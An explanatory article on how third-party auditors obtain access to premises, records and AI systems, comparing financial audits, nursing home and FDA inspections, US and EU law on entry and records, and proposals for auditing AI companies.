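# Auditors' access to premises, records and AI systems in third-party audits

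## What a third-party audit is, and what privileged access means

A third-party audit is a check of an organisation or product against stated criteria, done by a party independent of that organisation and of its customers. The organisation under audit is called the auditee. Accounting firms audit company accounts, government inspectors audit nursing homes, and certifiers visit farms that want to label their produce organic. In recent years researchers and some governments have proposed similar audits for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Most of what an auditor needs to see, such as ledgers, patient records or the inner workings of a computer system, is not public, so auditors usually need privileged access, meaning access to places, information, systems or people beyond what the public has. Older industries have long-standing rules on who gets such access and on what terms,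 but the AI industry has few.

### Three types of audit

Auditors in many industries use a definition of an audit published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets a set of requirements, called the audit criteria. These requirements may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies.

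Auditors sort audits by who does the checking and on whose behalf. In a first-party audit an organisation checks itself, as when a software company's quality team tests a product against the company's own rules. The audit is still first-party if a consultant does it on the organisation's behalf. In a second-party audit a customer or business partner does the checking. ANSI, the American standards institute, gives the example of a manufacturer that audits a component supplier's quality controls. In a third-party audit the auditor belongs to neither the organisation nor its customer or business partner. In a typical case, a certification body examines a company's information security against the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, then grants or refuses a certificate. ISO also counts audits by government agencies and regulators as third-party audits.

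*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that some people call any outside consultant a third party, while others hold that a consultant who depends on the auditee's fees provides no external oversight. Yet a financial audit counts as third-party even though the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, so the label alone guarantees little. Raji and colleagues argue that an audit may work no differently from a first-party audit if the auditee selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may look at, and faces few consequences afterwards.

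An audit also differs from open-ended research and from journalism, although all three can uncover the same fault. An auditor compares what an organisation or product does with an expectation set out in advance. A researcher may begin with a loose question, change it halfway and finish without a verdict, while a journalist looks for what the public ought to know and need not measure it against any standard. Raji and colleagues give an example from online advertising. "Is there bias?" is too vague to audit, but an auditor can determine whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the US Fair Housing Act. They add that journalists, academics and non-profit groups have exposed serious weaknesses in AI systems, though by convention such work does not count as auditing. People who study AI do not always follow this convention. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 academic study of bias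 in face-analysis software, is commonly called an audit, including in Raji and colleagues' own paper, *Outsider Oversight*.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tidier vocabulary for AI. It uses "assessment" for any effort to determine the properties of an AI system or company. An evaluation measures or analyses something, such as how well a system can write working attack code. A verification checks whether a specific claim is true. The paper reserves "audit" for a systematic, evidence-based examination that gives others assurance about a claim or a standard. Much of what outsiders now do for AI companies is evaluation in this sense, which can supply evidence for an audit but is not itself an audit.

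### Audit evidence and assurance

Audit evidence is the information on which an auditor bases a conclusion. The most detailed rules on it come from finance. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit public companies, and its standard *AS 1105* requires them to gather sufficient and appropriate evidence. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance to the point at issue and its reliability. Auditors cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type, and they must take account of evidence that contradicts management as well as evidence that supports it.

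Several of the PCAOB's rules on the reliability of evidence amount to rules about access. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than copies. Asking the company's staff is useful but never enough by itself to show that a control works. Watching people work is better, but it covers only the moment of the visit, and people may behave differently when observed. When a company supplies its own data, the auditor must test whether the data are accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to ensure this. An auditor who sees only documents that the company has put together can check the arithmetic in them but has no good way to find out what the company left out.

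Assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion gives its readers. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants, distinguishes two levels in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). For reasonable assurance, practitioners do enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then give a positive opinion, such as that a company has measured its emissions correctly. For limited assurance, they do less work, accept a higher risk, and report only whether they noticed anything that made them think the figures were materially wrong. Readers can easily mistake the second kind of statement for the first, but how much confidence "we found nothing" justifies depends on how thoroughly the practitioners looked.

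When a restriction keeps auditors from getting the evidence they need for either level, they call it a scope limitation. Under the IAASB standard, if a qualified conclusion would not inform readers adequately, the practitioner must decline to give any conclusion or, where the law allows, resign. Outside finance, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), a draft of the current edition, includes the milder advice that auditors should report significant obstacles they met.

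Brundage and colleagues apply graded assurance to AI, defining four levels. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one AI system and take the company's statements largely at face value. At the highest, they would be able to detect deliberate deception by the company, but this was not yet feasible in January 2026. Auditors get more access to non-public information at each higher level.

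Readers rely on auditors because they cannot inspect a company themselves. An investor cannot count the stock in a company's warehouses, and the company could not let every investor try. Even if the company published everything, most readers would lack the training to interpret it, and some of the material, such as security details, would help thieves. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) compares AI with aviation, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, norms and institutions behind it rather than the manufacturer's advertising. It finds that outsiders are poorly placed to tell whether AI developers act on their published principles, and suggests third-party auditing as an alternative to self-assessment. To give readers that assurance, an auditor has to see more than they can. An auditor limited to public material can still contribute skill and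 patience, but a diligent outsider could do the same work.

### Where privileged access comes from

Auditors can answer some questions without privileged access. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration notes in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that researchers can probe public-facing AI systems for weaknesses without anyone's help. A system's input data and decisions may be enough to show whether it has discriminated unlawfully. Other questions, such as how a company reached a design decision, require the company's cooperation. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in other fields and found that all of them included some route to confidential information.

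Auditors get that access through a legal power, a contract, or the auditee's goodwill. These differ in how easily someone can take the access away.

A legal power of access does not depend on the auditee's agreement. In the United States, for example, nursing home inspectors visit the premises, read clinical records and interview people without needing the operator's consent. Legal power is the most secure source of access, but a legislature can narrow it, and it may not work abroad. The PCAOB has a legal power to inspect audit firms, but Raji and colleagues cite research on auditors it could not inspect, typically auditors of foreign companies registered with the US securities regulator.

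A contract gives the auditor only the access that both sides agree to, and the auditee can negotiate for less before the work starts. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an outside audit of its product. According to Raji and colleagues, the auditor reviewed the documentation of only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Contracts also expire, and either side may decline to renew. Brundage and colleagues write that AI developers that give outsiders access to non-public information typically do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They recommend that these contracts state the conditions under which a company may restrict or revoke access.

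When access depends on goodwill, the auditee grants it voluntarily and can withdraw it at any time. The auditee can also limit access without refusing outright. When a group of social scientists tried to work with Facebook on its data, the company was slow to communicate and released incomplete data without a clear data dictionary, the document that explains what each field in a data set means. Raji and colleagues report that the researchers could not decipher the data.

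Access can come from more than one of these sources at once. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights organisation, demanded access to Facebook's system for delivering advertisements as part of a legal settlement, which is a contract that resolves a lawsuit. Outsiders who have none of the three sources must collect what they can from the public side of a system, and even that can be contested. Researchers at New York University who studied the same advertising system received a cease-and-desist order. The NTIA lists claims of contract or copyright violation among the risks to such researchers.

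### Access, independence, scope and disclosure

Debates about audits often confuse access with independence, scope and disclosure. Independence concerns who picks and pays the auditor, scope is the set of questions the auditor is to answer, and disclosure concerns what the auditor or anyone else may publish afterwards. The term "scope limitation" adds to the confusion because it refers to missing evidence. An auditor who has everything needed to answer a very narrow question faces no scope limitation.

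A hypothetical example shows how the four differ. A company stores vaccines in a warehouse and claims to keep them between 2 and 8 degrees Celsius. An auditor has to check its work.

Suppose first that the auditor has access and nothing more. The company lets her open every refrigerator and read every temperature record, but it picks and pays her, asks her only whether the thermometers are accurate, and keeps her report to itself. Suppose instead that the health ministry draws her name by lot and pays her fee, but the company sends her a two-page summary in place of the records. The question is still narrow and the report still secret. She is clearly independent, but she has hardly anything to judge.

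The company might also let her ask about anything, from the backup generator to the drivers' training, but answer every question with the same two-page summary and keep her report confidential. Her scope would then be very wide, but she would have to guess at the answers. Or it might hire her to answer only the question about the thermometers, send her the summary, and let her publish everything she writes. The public would then see her full report, but it would cover one question and rely on a two-page summary.

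In real audits the four tend to weaken together. Besides limiting what its auditor examined, HireVue commissioned the audit, controlled its scope and handled the public communication of the results. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another seller of hiring software, helped to frame the questions that its auditors asked. Raji and colleagues suspect that the effect of each of the four also depends on the others, and that access may only matter when the auditor is independent, but they leave the question open. If they are right, an auditee gains little credibility by giving access to an auditor it can dismiss for an unwelcome finding.

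### Terms for AI systems

In an AI audit, an auditor might ask to see the model, its training data, its weights or its checkpoints. A *model* is the trained program at the centre of an AI system, which turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *Training data* are the texts, images and other examples used to train it. A model's *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who obtains a copy of them can run the model without the company's safeguards. A *checkpoint* is a saved snapshot of the weights at one point in training, so a company usually holds many versions of what the public knows as one model.

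An *API*, or application programming interface, lets outside software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs without access to the weights. A *log* is a running record of events in a computer system, such as which training jobs ran and when. A *transcript* is the full text of one session with a model, including the user's messages, the model's replies and any actions it took with other software. A *chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before answering, and it can reveal capabilities and risks that the answer alone does not.

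The public usually uses a model through an API or a chat window, and the company controls access to everything else. Evaluators describe their access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, depending on how much of the model's internals they can see.

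## Access to premises and access to records

Privileged access mostly takes one of two forms. Raji and colleagues describe them as physical access to certain premises, which nursing home inspectors have, and access to records and documentation, which financial auditors have. Premises access is the right to enter a place and observe what is there and what happens there. Records access is the right to read or copy documents and data, wherever the auditee keeps them. An auditor who reads a company's ledger in its boardroom therefore has records access, but she doesn't have premises access unless she may also walk around and look.

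Most audits use access to both premises and records. Nursing home inspectors read records as well as visiting the homes, and Raji and colleagues list site visits among the methods of financial auditors. A few schemes in their survey rely on only one form of access. Organic farm certifiers use site visits, while the Federal Aviation Administration's whistleblower programme uses documents.

### What each form can establish

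An auditor who walks through a vaccine warehouse can see that a refrigerator door no longer closes properly, or that the thermometer hangs beside the cooling fan, where the air is colder than it is around the vaccines. The records probably won't include either problem, because the staff may not have noticed. The auditor can also watch people work, and may see drivers leave boxes in the sun during a break, which no driver would record in a log.

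She learns much less about the past from a visit. The warehouse may be cold and tidy in June even though a power cut spoiled half the stock in March, so she needs the temperature log and the delivery notes to find out what happened. Records are also better for checking quantities, since she can add up a year's deliveries in an afternoon, while counting them in person would take all year. They can also show who made a decision and what that person knew. If the manager read an email about the power cut and shipped the vaccines anyway, she could learn this from the records but not from inspecting the refrigerators.

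Records also have gaps, because they contain only what somebody chose to write down or set a machine to record. A blank line in a log can mean that nothing happened or that nobody was looking. An auditor with access to both the premises and the records can check one against the other. If the log shows 5 degrees and her own thermometer shows 9, she has reason to doubt the whole log, including the entries for months she could not observe.

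### How auditees can falsify each

An auditee can stage its premises for a visit. How well this works depends on what the auditor wants to see and how much warning the auditee gets. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a US Supreme Court case about workplace safety inspections, the government argued that employers cannot quickly hide or repair structural defects but can quickly alter or disguise many smaller hazards. For example, a factory manager has time to clear a blocked fire exit while the inspector signs in at reception, but not to install a sprinkler system. Researchers have tried to measure the effect of warning by comparing announced and unannounced visits.

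Unannounced inspections do not help if the deception is built into the premises. In the early 1960s Allied Crude Vegetable Oil, a New Jersey company, borrowed money against salad oil it claimed to hold in storage tanks. Inspectors who checked the tanks found oil, but it was only a layer floating on water. Records could have exposed the fraud, because the company's claimed stocks eventually exceeded the total that government statistics gave for the entire United States.

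An auditee can forge records, hand over genuine ones but leave out those that are damaging, or avoid writing certain things down at all. Auditors can expose a forgery by asking the document's supposed issuer. To catch selective disclosure, they need some way of knowing what exists, such as a numbered series of invoices or permission to search the files themselves. If nobody made a record, they have to watch people or question them. Forgery can also be less trouble than staging premises, because a company has to prepare its premises again for each visit but can show the same forged contract to every auditor who asks.

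### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after it could not account for €1.9 billion in cash. The money was supposedly in accounts that a trustee managed for Wirecard, first at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, and later at two banks in the Philippines. The accounting firm EY had audited Wirecard for about a decade and had approved its accounts up to 2018. In June 2020 the *Financial Times* reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY had not checked directly with OCBC that it held the cash, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

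The standard procedure for checking a bank balance is external confirmation. The auditor writes to the bank, at an address she has looked up herself, and asks what it holds for the company. The company has to authorise the bank to answer, but the reply goes directly to the auditor. If EY had done this in 2017, OCBC could have said what balance it held, if any, and EY could have discovered a missing balance about three years before Wirecard's collapse. Such an answer can be plain. In 2020 the two Philippine banks both said that Wirecard was not their client and that the documents bearing their names were forgeries. Within days Wirecard conceded that the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency.

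EY argued that even very thorough auditing may fail to uncover a fraud in which several parties collude. The argument has some merit, since Wirecard itself reported signs that someone on the trustee's side had supplied false balance confirmations, and a confirmation that passes through a colluding party may also be forged. It is weaker for the years in which, according to the *Financial Times*, EY did not ask the bank at all. EY needed a record that Wirecard did not control, and more access to Wirecard would not have provided one. EY could already read the company's own paperwork, and it would have learned nothing about an account in Singapore from a tour of the head office near Munich.

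### Entry and records in US law

US law treats entering a business and demanding its records as separate acts. The distinction comes from court decisions on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

*Barlow's* concerned the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the agency that enforces workplace safety rules. In September 1975 an OSHA inspector walked into the customer area of an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see the working areas. The firm had turned up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant. The inspector had none, and Barlow turned him away. The Supreme Court sided with Barlow by five votes to three. It wrote that without a warrant an inspector "stands in no better position than a member of the public", so he may look at whatever a customer could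 see but needs the owner's consent or a warrant to go further.

Under the Court's ruling, OSHA can get a warrant without suspecting a violation. It can show instead that it chose the firm under a neutral plan, based for example on how many people work in each industry in the area. It can also apply without telling the owner, so that the inspection is still a surprise. The Court left an exception for trades with a long history of close supervision, such as liquor and firearms, whose owners expect it when they enter the business. Justice Stevens, dissenting, would have allowed routine safety inspections without a warrant.

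In a footnote, the Court rejected the government's view that inspectors could examine documents without a warrant as broadly as OSHA's regulation allowed. The clause of the safety law that gives inspectors access to workplaces lists structures, machines, equipment and materials, but not records. A separate clause requires employers to keep certain records and make them available. The regulation had nevertheless let inspectors review records during a visit, including some that the law did not require employers to keep.

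Six years later, the US Supreme Court's *Donovan v. Lone Steer, Inc.* (1984) dealt with an agency that wanted only documents. The Department of Labor was investigating wages at a motel and restaurant in Steele, North Dakota, and asked to inspect two years of payroll records. The government's lawyer told the Court at oral argument that the employer, citing *Barlow's*, had said it would refuse. Two officials went to the motel and waited in the lobby for 20 to 30 minutes. They then served an employee with a subpoena, an order to produce documents, which directed the business to bring the records to the department's office in Bismarck, about 25 miles away.

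The Court unanimously held that the department needed no warrant, because its officials had not entered any non-public area against the owner's will. The subpoena still had to be limited in scope, relevant to its purpose and specific enough that complying would not be an unreasonable burden. The employer could also challenge it in court before facing any penalty. A business that could keep officials out of its back office might therefore still have to send them the records kept there.

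In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered police access to records kept on hotel premises. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest details at or near the reception desk for 90 days and to show them to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused could face six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four because hotel owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they risked arrest. Justice Scalia objected in his dissent that the ordinance let police look only at the register and gave them no power to enter non-public areas. The majority thought that even such a limited search required a chance to object.

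The city had argued that any delay would give owners time to falsify their registers. The Supreme Court answered that the police could obtain a warrant without notice, or guard the register until a hearing if they suspected tampering. Those remedies are workable for a paper register on a desk but harder to apply to a company's electronic files, which may be stored in several countries. A subpoena is easier to issue than a warrant, but the owner learns from it what the officials want before they have it, and a dishonest owner can use the time to alter or remove documents.

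### Entry and records in EU law

EU law treats access to records and access to premises separately. Article 58(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists the investigative powers of data protection authorities. Point (e) gives an authority access to all personal data and all information it needs for its tasks. Point (f) gives it access to premises, including data processing equipment, but only in accordance with EU or member state procedural law, a condition that point (e) does not include. National rules on entry, which may require a judge's approval, therefore apply to premises under point (f).

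EU competition law is more detailed. Regulation 1/2003 (consolidated version, EUR-Lex 2009) gives the European Commission two main ways to investigate companies that it suspects of, for example, fixing prices. The first, under Article 18, is to request information. The company then searches its own files and sends what the Commission asked for. After a simple request, the Commission can fine the company for an incorrect or misleading answer, but not for failing to answer. After a formal decision, it can also fine the company for a late or incomplete reply. These fines can reach 1% of annual turnover.

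Article 20 allows the Commission to send its own officials to enter a company's premises, examine and copy business records on any medium, seal rooms, and ask staff to explain facts or documents. The company must submit if the Commission has ordered the inspection by formal decision, and national authorities must help the officials, with the police if necessary. The Commission can search a manager's home only if it reasonably suspects that relevant business records are there and a national judge approves the search first.

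Officials on such an inspection are usually more interested in the files than in the building. Entering the premises lets them search the files themselves. A company that answers an information request may leave out an incriminating email and hope that nobody knows it exists. Leaving it out is harder when an official is reading the mailbox, although the official can still miss it, and the company may have deleted it beforehand.

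These are all powers of public officials. A private auditor cannot obtain a warrant, issue a subpoena, fine a company for a misleading answer, or have the police open the door if the company refuses her entry. Her access depends on her contract or on a law that obliges the auditee to grant it, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for auditors of very large online platforms.

### Cases that are hard to classify

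Some types of access, such as a sample that a manufacturer sends to a laboratory, do not fit easily into either category. The survey by Raji and colleagues lists laboratory tests as the means of access for audits of children's products and of telecommunications equipment already on the market. The tester does not enter the factory and need not read the manufacturer's files, because she can test the product itself, for example to find out whether a toy breaks into pieces small enough to choke a child. A manufacturer can cheat in ways specific to this type of access, by sending an unusually good sample or by building a product that recognises the test. Volkswagen did the latter with diesel cars whose software reduced emissions when it detected test conditions. A tester can guard against a special sample by buying the product in a shop, but this would not have helped with the Volkswagens, because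 customers' cars ran the same software.

Interviews are also neither access to premises nor access to records. A witness can describe a meeting that left no documents or physical trace. The auditor may talk to the witness at the company's offices or by telephone, and the place matters less than whether a manager is listening. The US safety law at issue in *Barlow's* lets inspectors question employees privately. Under Regulation 1/2003, the European Commission can fine a company that gives a misleading answer during an inspection, but interviews elsewhere require the person's consent, and the regulation provides no fine for lying in them. The Commission's consultation of July 2025 (*Consultazione Commissione UE 10 luglio 2025*) included an option to let it summon people for questioning. Even with such a power, investigators would have to allow for coached or mistaken witnesses.

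An auditor who enters a server hall, the room or building that houses a company's computers, has premises access. She can count the machines, see who has keys, and perhaps read the electricity meter. To learn what the machines are computing, she has to read logs or files, which is records access, and she could do so from another city. The GDPR makes a similar distinction, putting data processing equipment under access to premises and the data under access to information. An auditor may therefore have one kind of access without the other, and the kind she has may be of little use alone.

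Remote access to a live system is harder to classify. Suppose a bank gives an auditor a read-only account on its payments system, which she uses from her own office. This is records access by definition, but she can also watch payments arrive, which gives her some of the evidence about present conduct that she would otherwise get by visiting. She can choose what to open within the limits of her account, instead of waiting for a manager to send her files. However, she cannot see what employees do away from the system, and she may not be able to tell whether she has logged into the real system or a copy that the bank prepared for her. At the bank, she could at least compare her screen with an employee's.

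Another option in the European Commission's consultation would let officials inspect all of a company's business records without entering its premises, wherever the company stores them. The US think tank ITIF objected in its *Comments to the European Commission on the Revision of EU Antitrust Procedures* (2025) that the costs would probably far outweigh any evidentiary benefit. Other respondents wanted remote inspections to carry the same safeguards as visits or stronger ones, including legal representation and a clearly defined scope, according to *A New Dawn for Dawn Raids?*, a summary of the responses by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

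The case for equal safeguards is good. An official who reads a company's mailboxes from Brussels sees as much of its private business as one who reads them at its offices, and the company may find it harder to know what the remote official has opened. In December 2025 the news service MLex reported in *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* that the Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, with agreement among member states no earlier than 2027.

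Some companies let outsiders read sensitive documents only in a reading room on the company's site, often without a phone or permission to make copies. An auditor who travels there may spend all day on the site, but she has only records access, and in a narrower form than if the company had sent her the files. She may see nothing of the company's operations.

A company has an auditor read documents in a reading room on its premises to keep the information from leaving. A complete and genuine copy would serve the auditor just as well, and probably better, since she could take her time and compare it with other evidence. A nursing home inspector, however, visits to see whether residents are clean and hear how long a call bell rings before anyone comes, and no set of documents would replace that. An audit contract that promises "on-site access" may let the auditor move freely around the building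 or only read documents in a locked room.

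## How audits outside AI combine site visits and records

Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes from finance, health care, transport, environmental protection and other fields, nearly all of them in the United States. They grouped the schemes into first-, second- and third-party audits and recorded the same features for each scheme, including how it chooses its targets, who selects and pays the auditor, what access the auditor gets, and whether anyone publishes the results. Ten of the 13 are third-party schemes. Some rely on private laboratories or certifiers that the auditee pays, and others on inspections by public officials. The table shows the access that Raji and colleagues recorded for seven of the ten.

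| Scheme | Who selects and pays the auditor | Auditor's access |
|---|---|---|
| Children's products | Auditee | Laboratory tests |
| Organic labelling | Auditee | On-site visits |
| Medical Device Single Audit Program | Auditee | On-site visits; documents |
| Financial statements | Auditee | On-site visits; financial statements; governance frameworks |
| California greenhouse gas reports | Auditee | On-site visits; emissions and product data; interviews |
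| Clinical trials | Regulator | On-site visits; patient records |
| Nursing homes | Regulator | On-site visits; clinical records; surveys; interviews |

Five of the ten third-party schemes combine site visits with records. In telecommunications equipment, laboratories test models that anyone could buy, so Raji and colleagues' finding that every scheme gives auditors some confidential access overstates the access in that case.

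The survey gives less detail on the terms of access. An entry such as "on-site visits" does not show whether the auditee gets advance notice, whether its staff must answer questions, or what happens if it refuses. Some entries are also incomplete. The organic labelling entry, for example, lists only visits, although US organic rules also let certifiers read a farm's records. Raji and colleagues call their survey selective, and it does not cover bank examinations or international nuclear safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites both as examples of on-site evaluation that AI companies could learn from.

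### Financial statement audits

Until the late 1930s, American auditors could approve a company's accounts without looking at its inventory. The president of McKesson & Robbins, a drug wholesaler, exploited this by inventing a foreign trade in crude drugs. The fraud came to light in December 1938, and about $19 million of the company's reported $87 million in assets turned out not to exist. Its auditor, Price Waterhouse, had relied on paperwork for the inventory and the customers' debts. The following year the profession made it standard practice to watch inventory counts and to ask customers directly what they owed.

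Auditors now compare stock lists with warehouses in both directions. The PCAOB evidence standard separates the claim that a company's assets exist from the claim that its accounts are complete. An auditor tests existence by picking entries from the stock list and looking for the goods, and tests completeness by picking goods from the shelves and looking for them on the list. If the list shows 500 chairs and the auditor finds 300, the company has overstated its stock. If the auditor finds a pallet of chairs that is not on the list, she has reason to check whether the list omits other goods.

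Auditors receive some outside records through the company, such as a bank statement that the finance department forwards as an electronic file. A recent addition to the PCAOB standard requires the auditor to find out where such a file came from and how the company handled it. The auditor must also test either whether the company altered the file or the controls over its handling. The rule applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, according to the Wisconsin accountants' institute in *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025).

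In the United Kingdom, section 499 of the *Companies Act 2006* gives auditors the right to see a company's books, accounts and vouchers "at all times", in whatever form the company holds them. Auditors can also demand explanations from any officer or employee, from anyone else who holds the books, and from the company's UK subsidiaries and their staff and auditors. Former officers and employees must answer questions about the period when they were in post. Nobody has to reveal legally privileged material, such as a lawyer's confidential advice.

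Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor materially misleading information can go to prison for up to two years under section 501, *Auditor's rights to information*. Anyone who fails to answer without delay can be fined, unless a prompt answer was not reasonably practicable. The auditor can also ask a court for an injunction. Courts have rarely had to apply these penalties, and *Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors* (2021), an opinion article from the accountants' institute ICAEW, suggests that successful enforcement is almost nonexistent.

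Section 499 of the *Companies Act 2006* covers records and explanations but does not mention premises, so an auditor who wants to watch a stock count needs the company's cooperation. The company usually knows when she is coming, although US standards suggest surprise counts of stock or cash as one response to a risk of fraud. If the company refuses to let her into the warehouse, her main remedy is what she writes in her report. She must report any failure to get the information she needs, according to the official notes to the Act.

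### When a financial auditor cannot get the evidence

Financial auditors follow detailed rules on scope limitations. For example, a furniture retailer's managers might tell the auditor that she may not watch the year-end stock count. The Irish audit regulator, IAASA, revised its version of the international rules in May 2026, in *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026).

Government auditors must turn down an engagement if they learn beforehand that management's restrictions would leave them unable to give an opinion, unless the law obliges them to take it. IDI's checklist *Tool 12.b Monitoring Tool FA* (2025) reproduces this rule.

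Once she has started work, she must ask the managers to lift the restriction. If they refuse, she must tell the board, unless it consists entirely of those managers. She must also look for another way to get the evidence, such as counting the stock a week later and working backwards through the deliveries and sales. If that gives her enough evidence, she can carry on as normal, because under the standard a missed procedure is not a scope limitation when another procedure can replace it. She may still need to reconsider the risk of fraud, since the managers tried to keep her out of the warehouse.

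If the auditor finds no other way to check, she must judge how wrong the accounts could be. An error is material if it is big enough to matter to readers. It is also pervasive if it is not confined to particular items, if it could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if it concerns a disclosure that readers need to understand the accounts. Suppose the managers keep her out of only one shop that holds a modest share of the stock. The possible error is then material but not pervasive, so she gives a qualified opinion, meaning that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of what she could not check.

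If the managers have kept her out of every warehouse, and stock is most of what the retailer owns, the possible error is pervasive as well. She must then withdraw from the audit if that is practicable and legal. Otherwise she must disclaim an opinion, which means stating that she does not express one. An auditor instead gives an adverse opinion when she has enough evidence and it shows that the accounts are seriously wrong.

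Before an auditor withdraws, she has to tell the board about any misstatements she has found that would have affected her opinion. Auditors of Irish companies must generally also notify the regulator, IAASA, within a month of leaving office and give a reason if they resigned. IAASA can then ask why a company has lost its auditor.

The rules also cover the wording of the report. An auditor may not soften a qualified opinion with a phrase such as "subject to". If she disclaims an opinion, she must write that the company engaged her to audit the accounts, not that she audited them. She may not add a clean opinion on the parts she could check. She must also normally omit the section on key audit matters, because describing careful work could make the accounts seem more credible than they are.

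US rules are stricter towards clients that restrict an audit. Under PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017), an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client imposes a restriction that significantly limits the audit. According to the *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, a disclaimer does not meet SEC requirements, and SEC staff treat an audit with a scope qualification as if nobody had performed it. They may grant a waiver in rare cases. Without one, the company's annual report counts as late, and the company can lose the use of a shorter form for selling new securities. A company that keeps its auditor out of a warehouse may therefore find it harder to raise money.

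### US nursing home inspections

US nursing homes that take payment from Medicare or Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, must accept a health inspection about once a year. State agencies inspect the homes under the supervision of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid. The CMS manual allows up to 15 months between inspections of any one home, but each state must keep its average interval to 12 months.

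*Unannounced surveys*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires all standard inspections of nursing homes to come without warning. It sets a penalty of up to $2,000, which the government adjusts each year, for anyone who tips off a home. CMS checks annually that the states' schedules do not give the dates away. The manual has inspectors vary the time of day, the day of the week and the time of the month, because managers could prepare without a tip-off if inspectors always arrived on a Tuesday morning or visited homes in the same order every year.

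Once inside a nursing home, inspectors choose a sample of residents and compare their care with their clinical records. A chart may show that staff turned a bedridden woman every two hours to prevent pressure sores. An inspector can check her skin, watch whether anyone comes to turn her, and ask her, her daughter and the nurse on duty what usually happens. If the inspectors find seriously substandard care, they extend the inspection to more records and to the home's staffing and training. A later revision of the CMS manual updated the guidance on photography and residents' privacy because inspectors see people who are ill or undressed.

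A home that refuses inspectors immediate access without a compelling reason risks its public funding, because the inspector general of the US health department can exclude it from the federal programmes. If a home admits inspectors and they find violations, regulators can also use milder remedies. They can fine the home, stop payment for new residents or install a temporary manager, according to the Code of Federal Regulations.

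### Drug factories and clinical trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories and audits clinical trials. Section 374 of Title 21 of the US Code lets FDA officials enter factories and warehouses where companies make or hold food, drugs or medical devices. The officials must come at a reasonable time, show their credentials and hand over a written notice. They can give this notice on arrival, without warning the company beforehand. However, a 2017 amendment requires the agency to announce routine inspections of device makers in advance.

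Inspectors' right to see records depends on the product. In a food factory, their basic power covers equipment, materials, containers and labels, though other provisions give them access to some food safety records. In a human medicine factory, the power extends to records, files and processes that bear on whether the medicine complies with the law. Inspectors cannot use it to see financial data, prices or most personnel files. They routinely question employees, but section 374 does not require anyone to answer.

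Since 2012 the FDA has also had the power to demand a drug maker's records before a visit or instead of one, and the company has to send them at its own expense. Congress later extended the power to cover device makers and clinical trial sites. The agency used it heavily after March 2020, when the pandemic stopped most inspections. A records request saves travel and helps the FDA decide which factories to visit first, but the company could leave out or destroy damaging records.

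Inspectors on site have a better chance of noticing that records have been destroyed. In late 2022, FDA inspectors visited a factory in India owned by Intas, a maker of generic medicines. They found plastic bags full of shredded and torn documents, some of them on a truck, and reported that an employee had poured acid over discarded printouts from laboratory scales. Intas would be very unlikely to have sent the shredded papers in response to a request for records. The inspectors could not read everything the staff had destroyed, but they had direct evidence that the factory's remaining records were unreliable.

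Refusing an FDA inspection is a crime in the United States. The law also treats a drug as adulterated, and therefore illegal to sell, if its maker delays, limits or refuses an inspection. The adulteration rule matters most for foreign factories, because the FDA cannot force entry to them but can stop their products at the US border.

In clinical trials, inspectors compare the data that a company submitted with the patients' original records at the clinic. If the company reported that a patient's blood pressure fell by 20 points, the patient's chart should contain both readings. The FDA conducts these audits routinely and when someone complains about a researcher. Researchers must let inspectors read and copy their records. They can withhold patients' names unless the inspectors need to study particular cases more closely or suspect that the records do not describe real cases. The FDA can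 bar a researcher from future trials for repeatedly or deliberately breaking the rules, including the duty to give access.

### Bank examinations

Bank examiners work mainly with records, because loans and deposits have little physical form. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency examines national banks. Section 481 of Title 12 of the US Code lets its examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. Most banks must have a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months if they are small and healthy.

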